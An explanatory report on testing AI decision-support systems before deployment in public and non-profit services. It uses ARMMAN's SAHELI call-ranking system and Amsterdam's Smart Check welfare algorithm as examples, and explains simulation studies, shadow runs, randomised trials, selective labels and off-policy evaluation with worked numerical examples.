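# Testing AI decision-support systems before use in public and non-profit services: simulation, cost and legal requirements

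## What does testing before deployment involve, and who says it is the main cost?

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends, and leaves a person or an agency to act on the result. Staff in the social sector (public services and non-profits that provide welfare, health outreach, housing, child protection and similar help) use such systems to decide whom to call, investigate or help first. Testing before deployment means finding out whether a system does better than the existing process, in which caseworkers or fixed rules make the decisions, before it joins or replaces that process. Tests range from running the software over old records to trials with tens of thousands of people.

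### Two systems

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% of them drop out within three months, and the charity's health workers have time to phone only a small number each week to keep them listening. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe SAHELI, the system that picks whom to phone, in *Decisions and Deployment*. Each week, SAHELI classes a mother as engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. A model then uses her age, income, education and other registration details to estimate her transition probabilities, which are the chances that she moves from one state to the other in a week, with and without a phone call.

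Those probabilities are the inputs to a restless bandit, a model for sharing limited help among many people whose condition changes whether or not they are helped. The model gives each mother a priority score called the Whittle index, which is the smallest imaginary reward for not phoning her that would make a planner indifferent between phoning her and not. A mother whom a call is likely to bring back therefore scores higher than one who would keep listening anyway. Health workers phone the women with the highest scores. SAHELI went into use in April 2022 and, by the team's count, has benefited more than 350,000 mothers.

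Amsterdam built its system, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for closer review. For *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run tests on the data. Smart Check computed a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, and any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. The flag did not reject anyone, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated and a third took the final decision. The register now lists the system as out of use.

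Mistakes in the two systems do different kinds of harm, so a test that is harmless in one programme can be hard to justify in another. A mother whom SAHELI ranks too low misses a phone call, though she still gets the messages and can ask for a call herself. An applicant whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could get a home visit from an investigator.

### Five kinds of test

Not every team runs every test, but the order is fairly stable, and tests that could affect people come last. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for prescribing heart drugs, recommends testing on past data, then silent use on current patients, then early live use, and then a randomised trial. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) reports that the ARMMAN researchers tested their method in simulations and then in a field study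 before deploying it at scale.

The first step is a retrospective test, in which the team runs the system on past cases whose outcomes the agency has already recorded. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) used the records of 4,238 mothers who had joined ARMMAN's programme between May and July 2020 to compare four ways of sorting them into groups with similar behaviour. With 40 groups, the best method estimated the transition probabilities with an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.22 to 0.23 for the other three. Such a test measures how closely a model matches past records without changing anyone's treatment. Its weakness is that the existing process produced those records, so they may not reflect the agency's ordinary caseload. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation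 worthy", but in the city's ordinary work caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits.

In a simulation study, the system acts on modelled people, and a program called the simulator determines how each of them responds to each action. Researchers can then explore questions they cannot answer directly from records, such as what would have happened over many weeks if health workers had phoned different mothers. The study puts no real person at risk, but if the modelled people behave unlike the real ones, the first people to meet the system in live use will bear the consequences. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), a review of 112 papers on agentic AI (software that plans and acts over several steps) for social good, says that a simulation can test how the parts of a system coordinate but cannot establish that a community benefits.

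The next step is a shadow run, in which the system scores real incoming cases but nobody acts on the scores. The clearest descriptions come from hospitals. In the study *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists and clinicians could not see the software's output, patients received their usual care, and the team reviewed the output afterwards. A shadow run can show that data arrive late or incomplete, that the model performs worse for some groups, or that current cases no longer resemble the ones it was trained on. Because staff never see the scores, the run can't show how they would use them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that terms for the practice vary and that healthcare has no formal guidance on how to do it.

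Amsterdam's test of Smart Check fell somewhere between a retrospective test and a shadow run, because it used recent applications rather than incoming ones. The city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This gave the city new judgments on the model's flags, which old files alone could not have supplied.

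A live pilot is limited use of a system on real cases, with real consequences. Amsterdam let Smart Check screen every incoming welfare application from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports. (The register entry, apparently written beforehand, gives April to July.) Applicants now bore the risk, since a wrong flag could lead to a real investigation. The city learned things it could not have learned from earlier tests, such as how many investigations the system would generate in an ordinary month. But because Smart Check fully replaced the existing process during the pilot, the city had no caseworker decisions from the same period to compare with the model's.

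A randomised trial fills that gap. The agency randomly assigns people to be handled with or without the system, so a later difference between the groups is unlikely to come from anything else. In the ARMMAN study, Mate and colleagues divided 23,003 mothers into three groups for seven weeks. In one group, health workers phoned an average of 225 mothers a week chosen by the system. In another, they phoned the same number in list order. The third group got no extra calls. The system's group had 32% fewer drops in engagement than the group without extra calls, and a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred if the calls did nothing. The group phoned in list order had only 5% fewer drops, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

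Comparing the two groups that both got calls isolates the effect of the ranking. The system's advantage there was 28%, with about a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. The researchers count that as significant, but many statisticians would want a stricter threshold. The result is decent evidence that choosing the right people to call mattered, though it is weaker evidence than the headline figure.

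What a trial can show depends on its comparison group. Verma and colleagues report on a later ARMMAN trial of 34,453 mothers, some of whom answered questions about their health after giving birth. Among mothers the system picked, the researchers compared those whom health workers phoned with those nobody phoned. The mothers who got calls scored higher on whether they were still taking calcium pills (0.306 against 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1). This is evidence that calls help the mothers SAHELI picks, but it leaves open whether a simpler way of picking mothers would have worked as well.

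Public agencies can run such trials too, even where the stakes are high. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised real-time algorithm support for child-protection workers deciding which reports to investigate, with a sample of 4,681. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. A trial exposes people whose cases are handled with the system to its errors and withholds any help it brings from the other participants.

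Few projects reach field deployment. Of the 112 papers in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, 33 stopped at simulation, 23 reported a small-scale test and only 5 reported a field deployment. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) argues that even when systems do reach the field, researchers evaluate the results with too little rigour. Any account of testing costs has to allow for the many teams that never pay for the later tests.

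### Where the claim about cost comes from

The common claims that testing is the largest cost of deployment and that regulators require simulation both trace back to a short passage in a December 2024 paper, *Towards Foundation-model-based Multiagent System to Accelerate AI for Social Impact*. In it, Zhao, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) write that thorough testing often takes substantial manual effort because "detailed simulation studies are often required (e.g. by regulations or as precautionary measures)". They add that AI experts typically design each study by hand, from scratch. Elsewhere in the paper, they justify the caution by saying that a system that goes live without enough simulation may make poor decisions about crucial public resources.

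The passage supports much less than either claim. Zhao and colleagues never call testing the largest cost. They divide a project into three phases, and in the same paragraph they describe the other two as expensive as well. Formulating the problem and collecting detailed information about it "can be time-consuming and expensive". Designing a solution method can take significant time from AI experts and people who know the field, who have to collaborate on a method for every new application. Zhao and colleagues do not rank the three phases, and they give no hours, salaries or budgets that would let a reader rank them. They do say that manual testing burdens researchers and, even more, the staff of non-profits with few resources.

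The wording on regulation is just as loose. "By regulations or as precautionary measures" covers both legal duty and ordinary prudence, and Zhao and colleagues name no law, regulator or country. Their purpose also matters, because they propose to automate much of this work, including testing, and their case is stronger the more manual labour a project takes. They may well be right about the labour, but they offer only an experienced team's impression of it, with no measurement.

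They do cite one paper for the sentence, *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* by Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024). Yunfan Zhao, Aparna Taneja and Milind Tambe co-wrote both papers, so the citation is not independent support. Behari and colleagues wanted to let health officials change ARMMAN's priorities in plain language, for example by asking for a slight focus on the oldest mothers. A large language model turned each request into a scoring rule, and the team tried 16 requests on a simulator built from the records of 7,668 mothers. On a scale where 0 is choosing mothers at random and 1 is using a rule that people had written for the same request, the method averaged about 0.93, while ARMMAN's fixed goal of treating all mothers alike averaged 0.57. The test took place entirely in simulation, so no mother received a call because of it.

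Behari and colleagues don't mention a legal requirement to simulate anywhere in the paper, its appendices or its checklist. The only reference to laws and regulations is a line in the conference's standard checklist about keeping authors anonymous. ARMMAN's ethics board approved the use of the data, and the paper says that any real deployment would need comprehensive field testing, which would require approval from the relevant ethics boards first. The paper is a fair example of simulation used as a precaution, but it gives no evidence that the law requires it.

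An earlier paper, *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), which Tambe also co-wrote, divides the effort differently. It gives three reasons why this work takes more effort than research that only improves algorithms: data collection may be costly and slow, modelling the problem may require close collaboration with experts in the field, and evaluating the social impact may require long and complex field studies. The paper credits this list to the 2019 and 2020 calls for papers of AAAI, a large AI conference, so it reflects what conference organisers thought reviewers should allow for. Like the passage by Zhao and colleagues, it is not a measurement.

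The 2020 list includes testing, but as field evaluation. Perrault and colleagues argue that a model always simplifies reality and that only a field test can confirm that a project has met its goal. In health research, *AI as an intervention* also describes live validation as expensive, especially randomised trials. A claim about the cost of "testing" can therefore refer to a few experts writing a simulator or to months of fieldwork with thousands of people.

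Other stages can also take a lot of work. Perrault and colleagues describe a project in Los Angeles that chose homeless young people to spread advice on HIV prevention among their friends. The first algorithm worked well in a pilot, but it needed a map of the whole friendship network, which social workers had to gather on the ground over many weeks. To reduce this data collection, the team developed a version that surveyed only 18% of the young people and did equally well. At ARMMAN, Mate and colleagues found that it took time to fit the system to the charity's own rules, such as the limit on how often a mother may get a call.

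It therefore remains unclear whether testing is the largest cost of putting a decision-support system into use, and whether any regulator requires simulation specifically or just testing of some kind. Answering the first question takes figures for money and staff time at each stage, with simulation counted separately from field trials. The answer to the second depends on the wording of the rules.

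## How is a simulation study of a social programme built?

A simulation study of ARMMAN's phone calls takes six steps. The team chooses the states and actions, estimates transition probabilities from call records, sets the weekly budget of calls, picks the rules to test, simulates many weeks, and compares engagement overall and by group. Simulating the weeks is mostly mechanical, but the other five steps each require judgement that can heavily affect the results.

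### States and actions

The team first decides what the simulator will track. In SAHELI, it tracks whether each mother listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds each week. The charity has two possible actions, to phone her or not. The model omits anything else that happened to her that week, such as losing her phone.

Other definitions would have been just as reasonable. In *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier version of the system that updated each mother's state monthly and counted her as engaged if she listened for more than 30 seconds to at least half of the calls she answered. Under SAHELI's rule, a woman with no phone signal for a week becomes "not engaged", whereas the monthly rule ignores calls that never reached her. It is also unclear how much of a message 30 seconds covers.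 Mate and colleagues give the average message length as one minute and Behari and colleagues give it as 115 seconds, so 30 seconds is either half of a typical message or about a quarter. Choosing the right definition takes someone at the charity who knows how much a mother needs to hear to benefit, because call records don't show this.

The action needs a definition too, because health workers do not reach everyone they phone. In a pilot by Nishtala and colleagues, only 45.2% of calls succeeded. A simulator can treat the action as an attempted call or as a completed conversation, and a conversation will usually have the larger effect.

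### The restless bandit model

Once the team has chosen the states and actions, it can model the programme as a restless bandit. There are N mothers, each in state 1 (engaged) or state 0 (not engaged), and the charity can phone at most K of them a week. Each mother has four relevant transition probabilities, which give her chance of being engaged next week from each state, with and without a call.

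An engaged mother adds 1 to the week's score and a disengaged mother adds 0. The goal is to maximise the expected total score over the coming weeks, with a discount factor, β, making each later week count for a little less. *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets β to 0.9, so listening next week counts nine-tenths as much as listening this week.

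Finding the best possible plan is hopeless for a programme of any size. Two hundred mothers can be in 2^200 different combinations of states, which is more than a 1 followed by 60 zeros. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988 that looks at one mother at a time. Imagine that the planner earns a subsidy, λ, in every week that nobody phones her. If s is her current state, the two choices are worth the following:

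- Not phoning her: s + λ + β × (her expected future value without a call)
- Phoning her: s + β × (her expected future value after a call)

Her "future value" is the best total the planner can expect from her starting next week, including later subsidies. SAHELI's priority score, the Whittle index, is the smallest subsidy λ at which calling her and not calling her are equally good. The K mothers with the highest scores get the calls.

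The shortcut relies on a condition called indexability. If not phoning a mother is the better choice at one level of subsidy, it must remain the better choice at every higher level. Nishtala and colleagues used the index without proving that their model meets this condition, arguing that the index has worked well in many settings where the condition is unproven.

### From call records to probabilities

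To estimate the probabilities, an analyst breaks each mother's history into short entries that give her state in one week, whether she got a call, and her state the next week. If the records show 40 cases in which a health worker phoned a disengaged mother of a given type, and the mother was engaged a week later in 20 of them, the estimate is 0.50. With only 40 cases, though, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.65.

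ARMMAN's records contain many weeks without a call but few with one, so the team has to pool data from different mothers. The method that worked best for Mate and colleagues grouped women by how they behaved when nobody phoned them, then trained a model to predict a new mother's group from her registration details. Using 40 groups instead of 20 cut the average error by about a third but left only about 106 mothers in each group. A few groups had no usable record of what happened after a call, and the researchers filled those gaps with a rule of thumb.

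Choosing the number of groups and filling the gaps both take judgement. The choice of whom to phone depends on the effect of a call, which is the quantity with the least data behind it. The grouping also assumes that mothers who behave alike without a call will respond alike to one. ARMMAN's staff told Liang and colleagues that they expected some such relationship, but Liang and colleagues built it into their own method more cautiously, starting from no relationship and inferring one from the data. A separate problem, common to past records in general, arises if health workers chose whom to phone for reasons connected with how the women would respond.

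Verma and colleagues describe two ways of training a model to predict the probabilities directly from registration details. One makes the predictions as accurate as possible, and the other tunes the model to produce a good list of mothers to phone, even if some of its probabilities are slightly off. They recommend the second, but a simulator, unlike a ranking system, must estimate what would happen to everybody, including the women who never make the list, so accurate probabilities matter more there.

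### The weekly budget, with an example by hand

The team has to decide whether to set the budget, K, to the charity's current staff capacity or to the capacity it hopes to have next year. Liang and colleagues put ARMMAN's capacity at about 2% of its mothers a week. A good ranking can help more when calls are scarcer, and no ranking would make any difference if the charity could phone everyone.

An invented example shows how the probabilities and the budget combine. A programme has 100 disengaged mothers of type A and 100 of type B, and can make 20 calls this week. Without a call, a mother of either type has a 0.10 chance of re-engaging, so about 20 of the 200 would re-engage if the programme called no one. A call raises the chance to 0.50 for type A and 0.15 for type B.

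Phoning 20 mothers of type A brings back 20 × 0.40 = 8 more mothers than phoning nobody. Splitting the calls equally between the two types brings back 10 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.05 = 4.5 more. Phoning only type A therefore brings back 3.5 more mothers a week than splitting the calls, which would be a strong argument for the system.

Now suppose the estimate for type A was wrong, and a call really lifts the chance only to 0.20.

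| Who gets the 20 calls | Extra mothers re-engaged if a call lifts A to 0.50 | Extra mothers re-engaged if a call lifts A to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A only | 8 | 2 |
| 10 of each type | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Type B only | 1 | 1 |

The advantage of phoning only type A over an equal split falls from 3.5 mothers to 0.5. The ranking is still correct, because type A still responds better, but most of the reason for building the system is gone. A simulator with 0.50 hard-coded would still give an advantage of 3.5, whatever real mothers did.

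Even careful researchers can make this kind of error. Suppose the 0.50 came from women who answered the phone, but health workers reach only 45.2% of the women they call, as in the pilot by Nishtala and colleagues. If a missed call has no effect, an attempted call raises the average type A mother's probability to about 0.28, and calling 20 of them brings back 3.6 extra mothers instead of 8.

The example includes only the benefit one week ahead, but the Whittle index also accounts for how long the benefit lasts. Suppose an engaged mother of either type has a 0.8 chance of staying engaged from one week to the next, with or without a call, and β is 0.9. Being engaged is then worth about 2.7 more weeks of listening than being disengaged (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.1))). With the original probabilities, the index is 0.9 × 0.40 × 2.7 = 0.97 for a disengaged mother of type A and 0.9 × 0.05 × 2.7 =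 0.12 for one of type B. If type A mothers had only a 0.3 chance of staying engaged, their index would drop to about 0.44, even though the calls worked as well as before.

### Rival rules

A simulation can only show that a system beats the rules it is compared with. The most important comparison for a charity is with its existing process, which researchers don't always include. Behari and colleagues compared their method with random calling, ARMMAN's fixed goal, the human-written rules and phoning nobody. Liang and colleagues used random calling, two other learning methods, and an "oracle" that is given the true probabilities and so shows roughly how much there is to gain. Neither group simulated phoning in list order, which Mate and colleagues used as a comparison in the field. Random calling is a fair substitute for list order only if a mother's place on the list is unrelated to her behaviour.

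It can be useful to test simple methods alongside complex ones. Liang and colleagues also tried a greedy rule, which phones the mothers whose chance of being engaged next week would rise most if they were called. It performed about as well as the Whittle index in their simulations, including the one that used ARMMAN's data. Without this comparison, a team might have concluded that the more elaborate index was necessary. In the same ARMMAN simulation, a learning method with good long-run theoretical guarantees did worse than random calling for the whole 40 weeks. Those guarantees apply over periods much longer than a pregnancy.

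### Running the weeks

In each simulated week, the rule picks K mothers to call, and the program then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every mother in the model. A disengaged type A mother becomes engaged if her number is below 0.50 when she was called, or below 0.10 when she wasn't. The program then counts the engaged mothers and carries the new states into the next week.

Researchers repeat a simulation with different random draws because chance can decide the result of a single run. In the worked example, luck alone would put the equal split ahead of phoning only type A in about a quarter of single-week comparisons. Averaging over 1,000 runs reduces the typical error in the difference to about 0.2 mothers, far less than the 3.5-mother advantage of phoning only type A. Behari and colleagues used 200 sets of draws for each request, and Liang and colleagues used 100 for their ARMMAN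 simulation.

Repeating the simulation reduces only random error. If the true probability for type A is 0.20 but the simulation uses 0.50, a thousand runs will give a precise but wrong answer. The error bars on a simulation result usually don't account for errors in the probabilities, and readers can easily mistake them for a measure of confidence in the system itself.

### Comparing the results

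The simplest outcome is the total number of weeks in which mothers were engaged, but the way researchers report it can mislead. Liang and colleagues report that, with 10 calls a week for 500 mothers, their method increased engagement by 61% compared with the next best. The percentage compares the two methods' gains over random calling, about 140 extra weeks of listening against 87, rather than their total listening. The difference of 53 weeks is about 0.3% of the 20,000 simulated weeks (500 mothers for 40 weeks each). That is still a decent gain for the effort, since the simulated charity made only 400 calls.

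Totals can also hide who benefits. In the worked example, phoning only type A gains 8 mothers of type A and none of type B. If type B mothers are poorer, the charity may prefer a smaller total gain that includes some of them. Someone has to decide which groups to compare and what to measure. Behari and colleagues calculated each group's share of all engaged weeks, but that share also reflects the group's size and how much its members would have listened anyway. Subtracting each group's result in a run with no calls would isolate the effect of the calls.

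Some comparisons are impossible because the data are missing. ARMMAN, for example, does not record caste or religion, according to Behari and colleagues. There are good reasons not to collect such sensitive details, but without them a simulator built from ARMMAN's records cannot show whether a ranking neglects a particular caste.

### Three simulators for one programme

Researchers have built at least three simulators for ARMMAN's calls, including those by Behari and colleagues and Liang and colleagues. Xiong and Tambe (2025) built a third for *VORTEX*, which aimed to let a charity adjust its priorities in ordinary language without losing much total engagement. All three use two states, two actions and a cap on calls, but they differ in almost everything else.

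| | Behari and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Xiong and Tambe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled mothers | Drawn from the records of 7,668 women | 500 at a time, using details of 24,011 women | 800 invented women in 8 equal types |
| Source of probabilities | One set estimated per woman from 7 weeks of records | ARMMAN's own estimates for women with each risk score | One set written down for each type |
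| Change over time | None | A gradual drift | None |
| Length of a run | 10 steps | 40 weeks | 50 weeks |
| Calls | 20% of the women in the records got at least one contact in 7 weeks | At most 5% of mothers a week | 400 a week, or 50% of mothers |

Behari and colleagues stayed closest to individual records, but seven weeks of data is very little for estimating four probabilities. No health worker contacted roughly 6,100 of the women in that time, so the simulator's assumptions about how they respond to a call have to come from data on other women.

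Liang and colleagues started from a risk score that ARMMAN uses. A mother gets one point for limited schooling, one for low household income and one if her phone belongs to her husband or the family. Her score, from 0 to 3, determines which of ARMMAN's estimates applies to her. This bases the simulator on the charity's own knowledge but simplifies the mothers, whose age and language have no effect on their simulated behaviour. The researchers then used a smooth mathematical curve to add the drift over time, which produced a slight decline in listening.

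Xiong and Tambe's simulator is the least like the real programme. They list the probabilities for all eight types but give no data source. In every type, a call raises a disengaged mother's chance of re-engaging by between 40 and 65 percentage points. Their simulated charity can also phone half its mothers every week, about 25 times ARMMAN's actual share. When the system only maximised engagement, 78% of its calls went to high-income mothers. A request to favour low-income mothers raised their share from 22% to 75%. This shows that the method can redirect calls, but the original imbalance results from the invented numbers and is not evidence that ARMMAN's real calls favour richer women.

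Each team assembled its own population and probabilities and chose its own budget and length of run. Some of these differences were unavoidable because the studies asked different questions. Liang and colleagues needed behaviour that changes over time, and Behari and colleagues needed enough personal details to test requests about particular groups. But all three studies could have shared the weekly loop, the cap on calls, the random and no-call rules and the basic checks. Liang and colleagues did reuse another project's public code for computing the Whittle index.

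The data are harder to share. Liang and colleagues published the code for their method and for their fully artificial experiments, but under ARMMAN's privacy rules they cannot release the women's details, the risk scores or the scripts that generate the realistic simulator. The only probabilities anyone can copy are the ones Xiong and Tambe invented. ARMMAN could still have kept one simulator in-house and let approved researchers run their methods on it. Milind Tambe co-wrote all three papers, so the teams at least knew of each other's work.

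Results are hard to compare when studies use different simulators. Behari and colleagues found that their method came close to matching rules written by people when they tested it on their own simulator. When Xiong and Tambe ran the same method on a different simulator, its total engagement swung widely and at one point dropped sharply. The two studies also used different versions of Google's Gemini language model and measured success differently, so readers can't tell from the papers whether the method is fragile or the results differed because the tests did.

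### Verification and validation

Verifying a simulator means checking whether its code does what its builders intended, and validating it means checking whether the model matches the world closely enough for the purpose at hand. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains 43 requirements, with separate ones for verification and validation. NASA developed the standard partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident, to reduce the risk of decisions that rely on models. It does not bind charities, but it is a useful example of what an organisation requires when a wrong model could kill people.

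Health researchers have a standard closer to ARMMAN's situation. Two professional societies, one for health economics and one for medical decision making, recommend five kinds of check. *Validation of the Prevention Impacts Simulation Model (PRISM)* applies them to a model of public health policies. One of the five is verification, which the societies call "internal validation".

Verification is the easiest to carry out. *Causal evidence in health decision making* lists calculations by hand and tests with extreme values among the usual methods, and the worked example allows both. With no calls, the simulator should produce an average of 20 re-engaged mothers. With 20 calls to type A, the average should be 28. If a programmer sets the effect of a call to zero, every rule should do equally well. No rule should ever make more than K calls. A simulator could pass all these tests with the wrong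 figure for type A, because they check only whether the code does what its builders intended.

Face validation means asking people who know the subject whether the model looks right. In Liang and colleagues' simulator, calls helped and engaged mothers tended to stay engaged, and ARMMAN's representatives said these patterns were reasonable. Experts can catch an absurd model this way, but hardly anyone could tell by looking whether a call raises a mother's chance of being engaged to 0.50 or to 0.20.

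Cross-validation compares the results of different models of the same problem. Researchers could cross-validate the three ARMMAN simulators by running the same rules on each with the same budget. If a system performed best on all three, its success would at least not depend on one team's assumptions.

External validation compares the model's output with real data. Before testing any methods, Liang and colleagues had ARMMAN's academic collaborators confirm that the simulator's output reasonably reflected the real data. This was the right order because it stopped them from adjusting the simulator to suit their own method. But their agreement with ARMMAN prevents them from publishing the comparison, so outsiders cannot check it.

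Predictive validation is the most demanding of the five. The team writes down what the model predicts, then waits and compares the prediction with what happens. *Causal evidence in health decision making* says that researchers rarely do it. In *Policy models for preventative interventions in cardiometabolic diseases*, a review of models for preventing conditions such as heart disease and diabetes, every study had checked face and internal validity, but only 53% had done external validation. The PRISM team skipped predictive validation because nobody had followed the effects of the policies for ten years or more. That reason applies less to ARMMAN, since a prediction about phone calls can be tested within weeks.

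How much validation a simulator needs depends on its use. *Validation of population-based disease simulation models* cites a definition that ties validity to a model's intended purpose, and describes validation as gathering evidence that is never entirely complete. Invented probabilities may be good enough to test whether a method responds to a request to favour poorer mothers, but they are no use for predicting how many mothers a charity will keep in its programme.

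Comparing a model's output with real outcomes can weaken the case for the model, as an early check by Nishtala and colleagues shows. They ranked the mothers in their pilot by Whittle index, then took the top 100 among those whom health workers had tried to phone and the top 100 among those who got no intervention. Afterwards, 33.8% of the first group and 19.9% of the second were highly engaged, which the researchers took as a sign that the ranking was useful. But across everyone in the pilot, the figures were 37.6% with calls and 23.3% without. The gap is about 14 percentage points in both comparisons, so the check gives no sign that the ranking found mothers who respond better than average to a call. The researchers caution that a full evaluation would need a new study with new calls.

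## Why can past records not show how a new system will perform?

Past records show only what happened after the decisions an agency actually made. If a health worker phoned a mother one week, ARMMAN's records show whether she listened to its health messages the next week, but nothing can show whether she would have listened without the call. If nobody phoned her, nothing can show whether she would have listened after a call. A new system is meant to make different decisions from the existing process, and the records don't show what would have happened after those decisions.

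Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, send about half of all reports for investigation. According to *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), 25% of cases led to another report within six months. The estimated rate would be 30% if the county investigated nobody and 20% if it investigated everybody. A model trained on the records learns the 25% rate, which mixes investigated and uninvestigated cases, but a call worker deciding whether to investigate needs to know the risk without an investigation. The error is largest for the families whom investigation helps most, because the county's intervention makes their recorded risk look low.

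### Errors that only investigators can find

Sometimes the records contain no outcome for the people an agency did not select. A welfare office discovers an error in a claim only if someone investigates it, so its records don't show whether an unchecked claim is correct. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that child protection agencies also observe some outcomes, such as foster placement, only for the cases they investigate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come to court.

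Suppose a welfare office received 10,000 claims last year, investigated 1,000 and found errors in 300, a hit rate of 30%. A new system, run over the same claims, picks a different set of 1,000. Investigators had already checked 400 of these and found errors in 160, a hit rate of 40%, but nobody checked the other 600. The system's hit rate across all 1,000 could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if none of the unchecked claims contained errors, to 76%, if all of them did. The records can't show whether the system would find about half as many errors as the caseworkers did or more than twice as many.

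D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls cases like those 600 an "ambiguous set" and describes encountering them while advising a small-loans company. The company knew who had repaid, so it could use its records to test software that was stricter than its loan officers. But it had no repayment outcomes for applicants whom the officers had refused and the software would accept. Similarly, a welfare office can use old records to test a system that only removes cases from its list of investigations, but not one that finds new people to investigate, which is often the reason for buying a system.

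D'Amour's article comments on a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The method uses a randomised trial in which some staff get AI advice and others don't. The trial gives a direct estimate of the difference between the two groups. It gives only a range of estimates for software deciding alone, but that range is narrower than the records of a single group of staff would allow.

Counting every unchecked claim as correct is one way an algorithm can inherit the bias of earlier decisions. If caseworkers rarely checked self-employed people, the records would make the self-employed look unusually honest. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes this problem, using police searches as its example.

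Another option is to reweight the checked claims until they resemble the whole caseload. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer, rather than a range, by assuming that every kind of case had some chance of selection and that the records include everything that guided the selection. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when nothing relevant is missing from the records. If experienced caseworkers always approve a certain kind of claim without checking it, there are no checked claims of that kind to reweight.

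### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new decision rule would perform from data collected under an old one. Its basic formula reweights each record:

Estimated value of the new rule = (1/n) × Σ [ r × π_new(a | x) ÷ π_old(a | x) ]

Here n is the number of records, a is the recorded action, x is the person's details, and r is the reward, for example 1 if a mother listened the following week and 0 if she didn't. The probability that a rule takes action a for a person with details x is π. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) calls the new rule's probability divided by the old rule's the importance weight. If the new rule would phone a certain kind of mother twice as often as the old rule did, each phoned mother of that kind counts double.

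Reweighting past records becomes unreliable when the old and new rules differ a lot. Suppose the old rule phoned a group of mothers 2% of the time, at random, and the new rule would phone all of them. Each record with a call gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. Each record without one gets a weight of 0, because the new rule would always call. Out of 5,000 records, only about 100 show what happens when a mother is called.

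If 30 of those 100 women listened the next week, the estimate is 30 × 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.30. One more listener would have raised it by a percentage point. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.19 to 0.41, whereas calling all 5,000 would have narrowed it to about 0.29 to 0.31. The 2% is realistic because ARMMAN can phone roughly that share of mothers in a week. The estimate becomes less precise as a plan covers more weeks, because the weights multiply. For a plan that phones the same mother two weeks running, the weight is 50 × 50 = 2,500, and only about two of the 5,000 records would be usable.

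If the old rule never phoned the group, the formula divides by zero and no estimate exists, however many records there are. Fixed rules often cause this problem, because a rule such as "phone everyone who has missed three weeks" gives each kind of mother a probability of being phoned of either 0 or 1. SAHELI phones the mothers with the highest scores, so its records will have much the same defect when someone wants to test its successor.

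The formula also needs the probability with which the old rule chose each option. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), who worked at Yahoo, say in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that analysts can usually model the past rule quite well. This is easier to believe when a website's software chose the adverts than when a caseworker reacted to something in a caller's voice.

### The doubly robust version

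A different approach is to train a model to predict each person's outcome under each action, then average its predictions for the actions the new rule would choose. The result is steadier than the weighted estimate, but it can be badly wrong if the model is. The doubly robust estimate, which Dudík and colleagues applied to this problem, starts from the prediction and uses the real records to correct it:

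Estimate = average of [ predicted reward under the new rule + importance weight × (actual reward − predicted reward for the recorded action) ]

In the example, suppose the model predicts that 40% of mothers will listen after a call, but in the 100 real calls only 30% did. The correction subtracts 10 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 30%.

The doubly robust method gets its name because its estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the old rule's probabilities are right. If both are slightly wrong, the errors partly cancel. Suppose the prediction is 0.10 too high and the analyst believes the old rule called 2.5% of the group when it really called 2%. The prediction alone is off by 0.10 and the weighted estimate alone by 0.06, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.02. In tests on nine public datasets with known answers, Dudík and colleagues found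 that the prediction method had far more bias, and that the doubly robust estimate had less overall error than plain weighting. Later work such as *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) reduces the largest weights, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate steadier.

Even with a perfect prediction, the margin of error in the example shrinks only from about 11 percentage points to 9, because there are still only 100 calls. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) explains that the variance depends largely on how similar the new rule is to the old one. If the old rule never called the group, there is no data to correct the prediction, so the estimate is only as accurate as the prediction itself.

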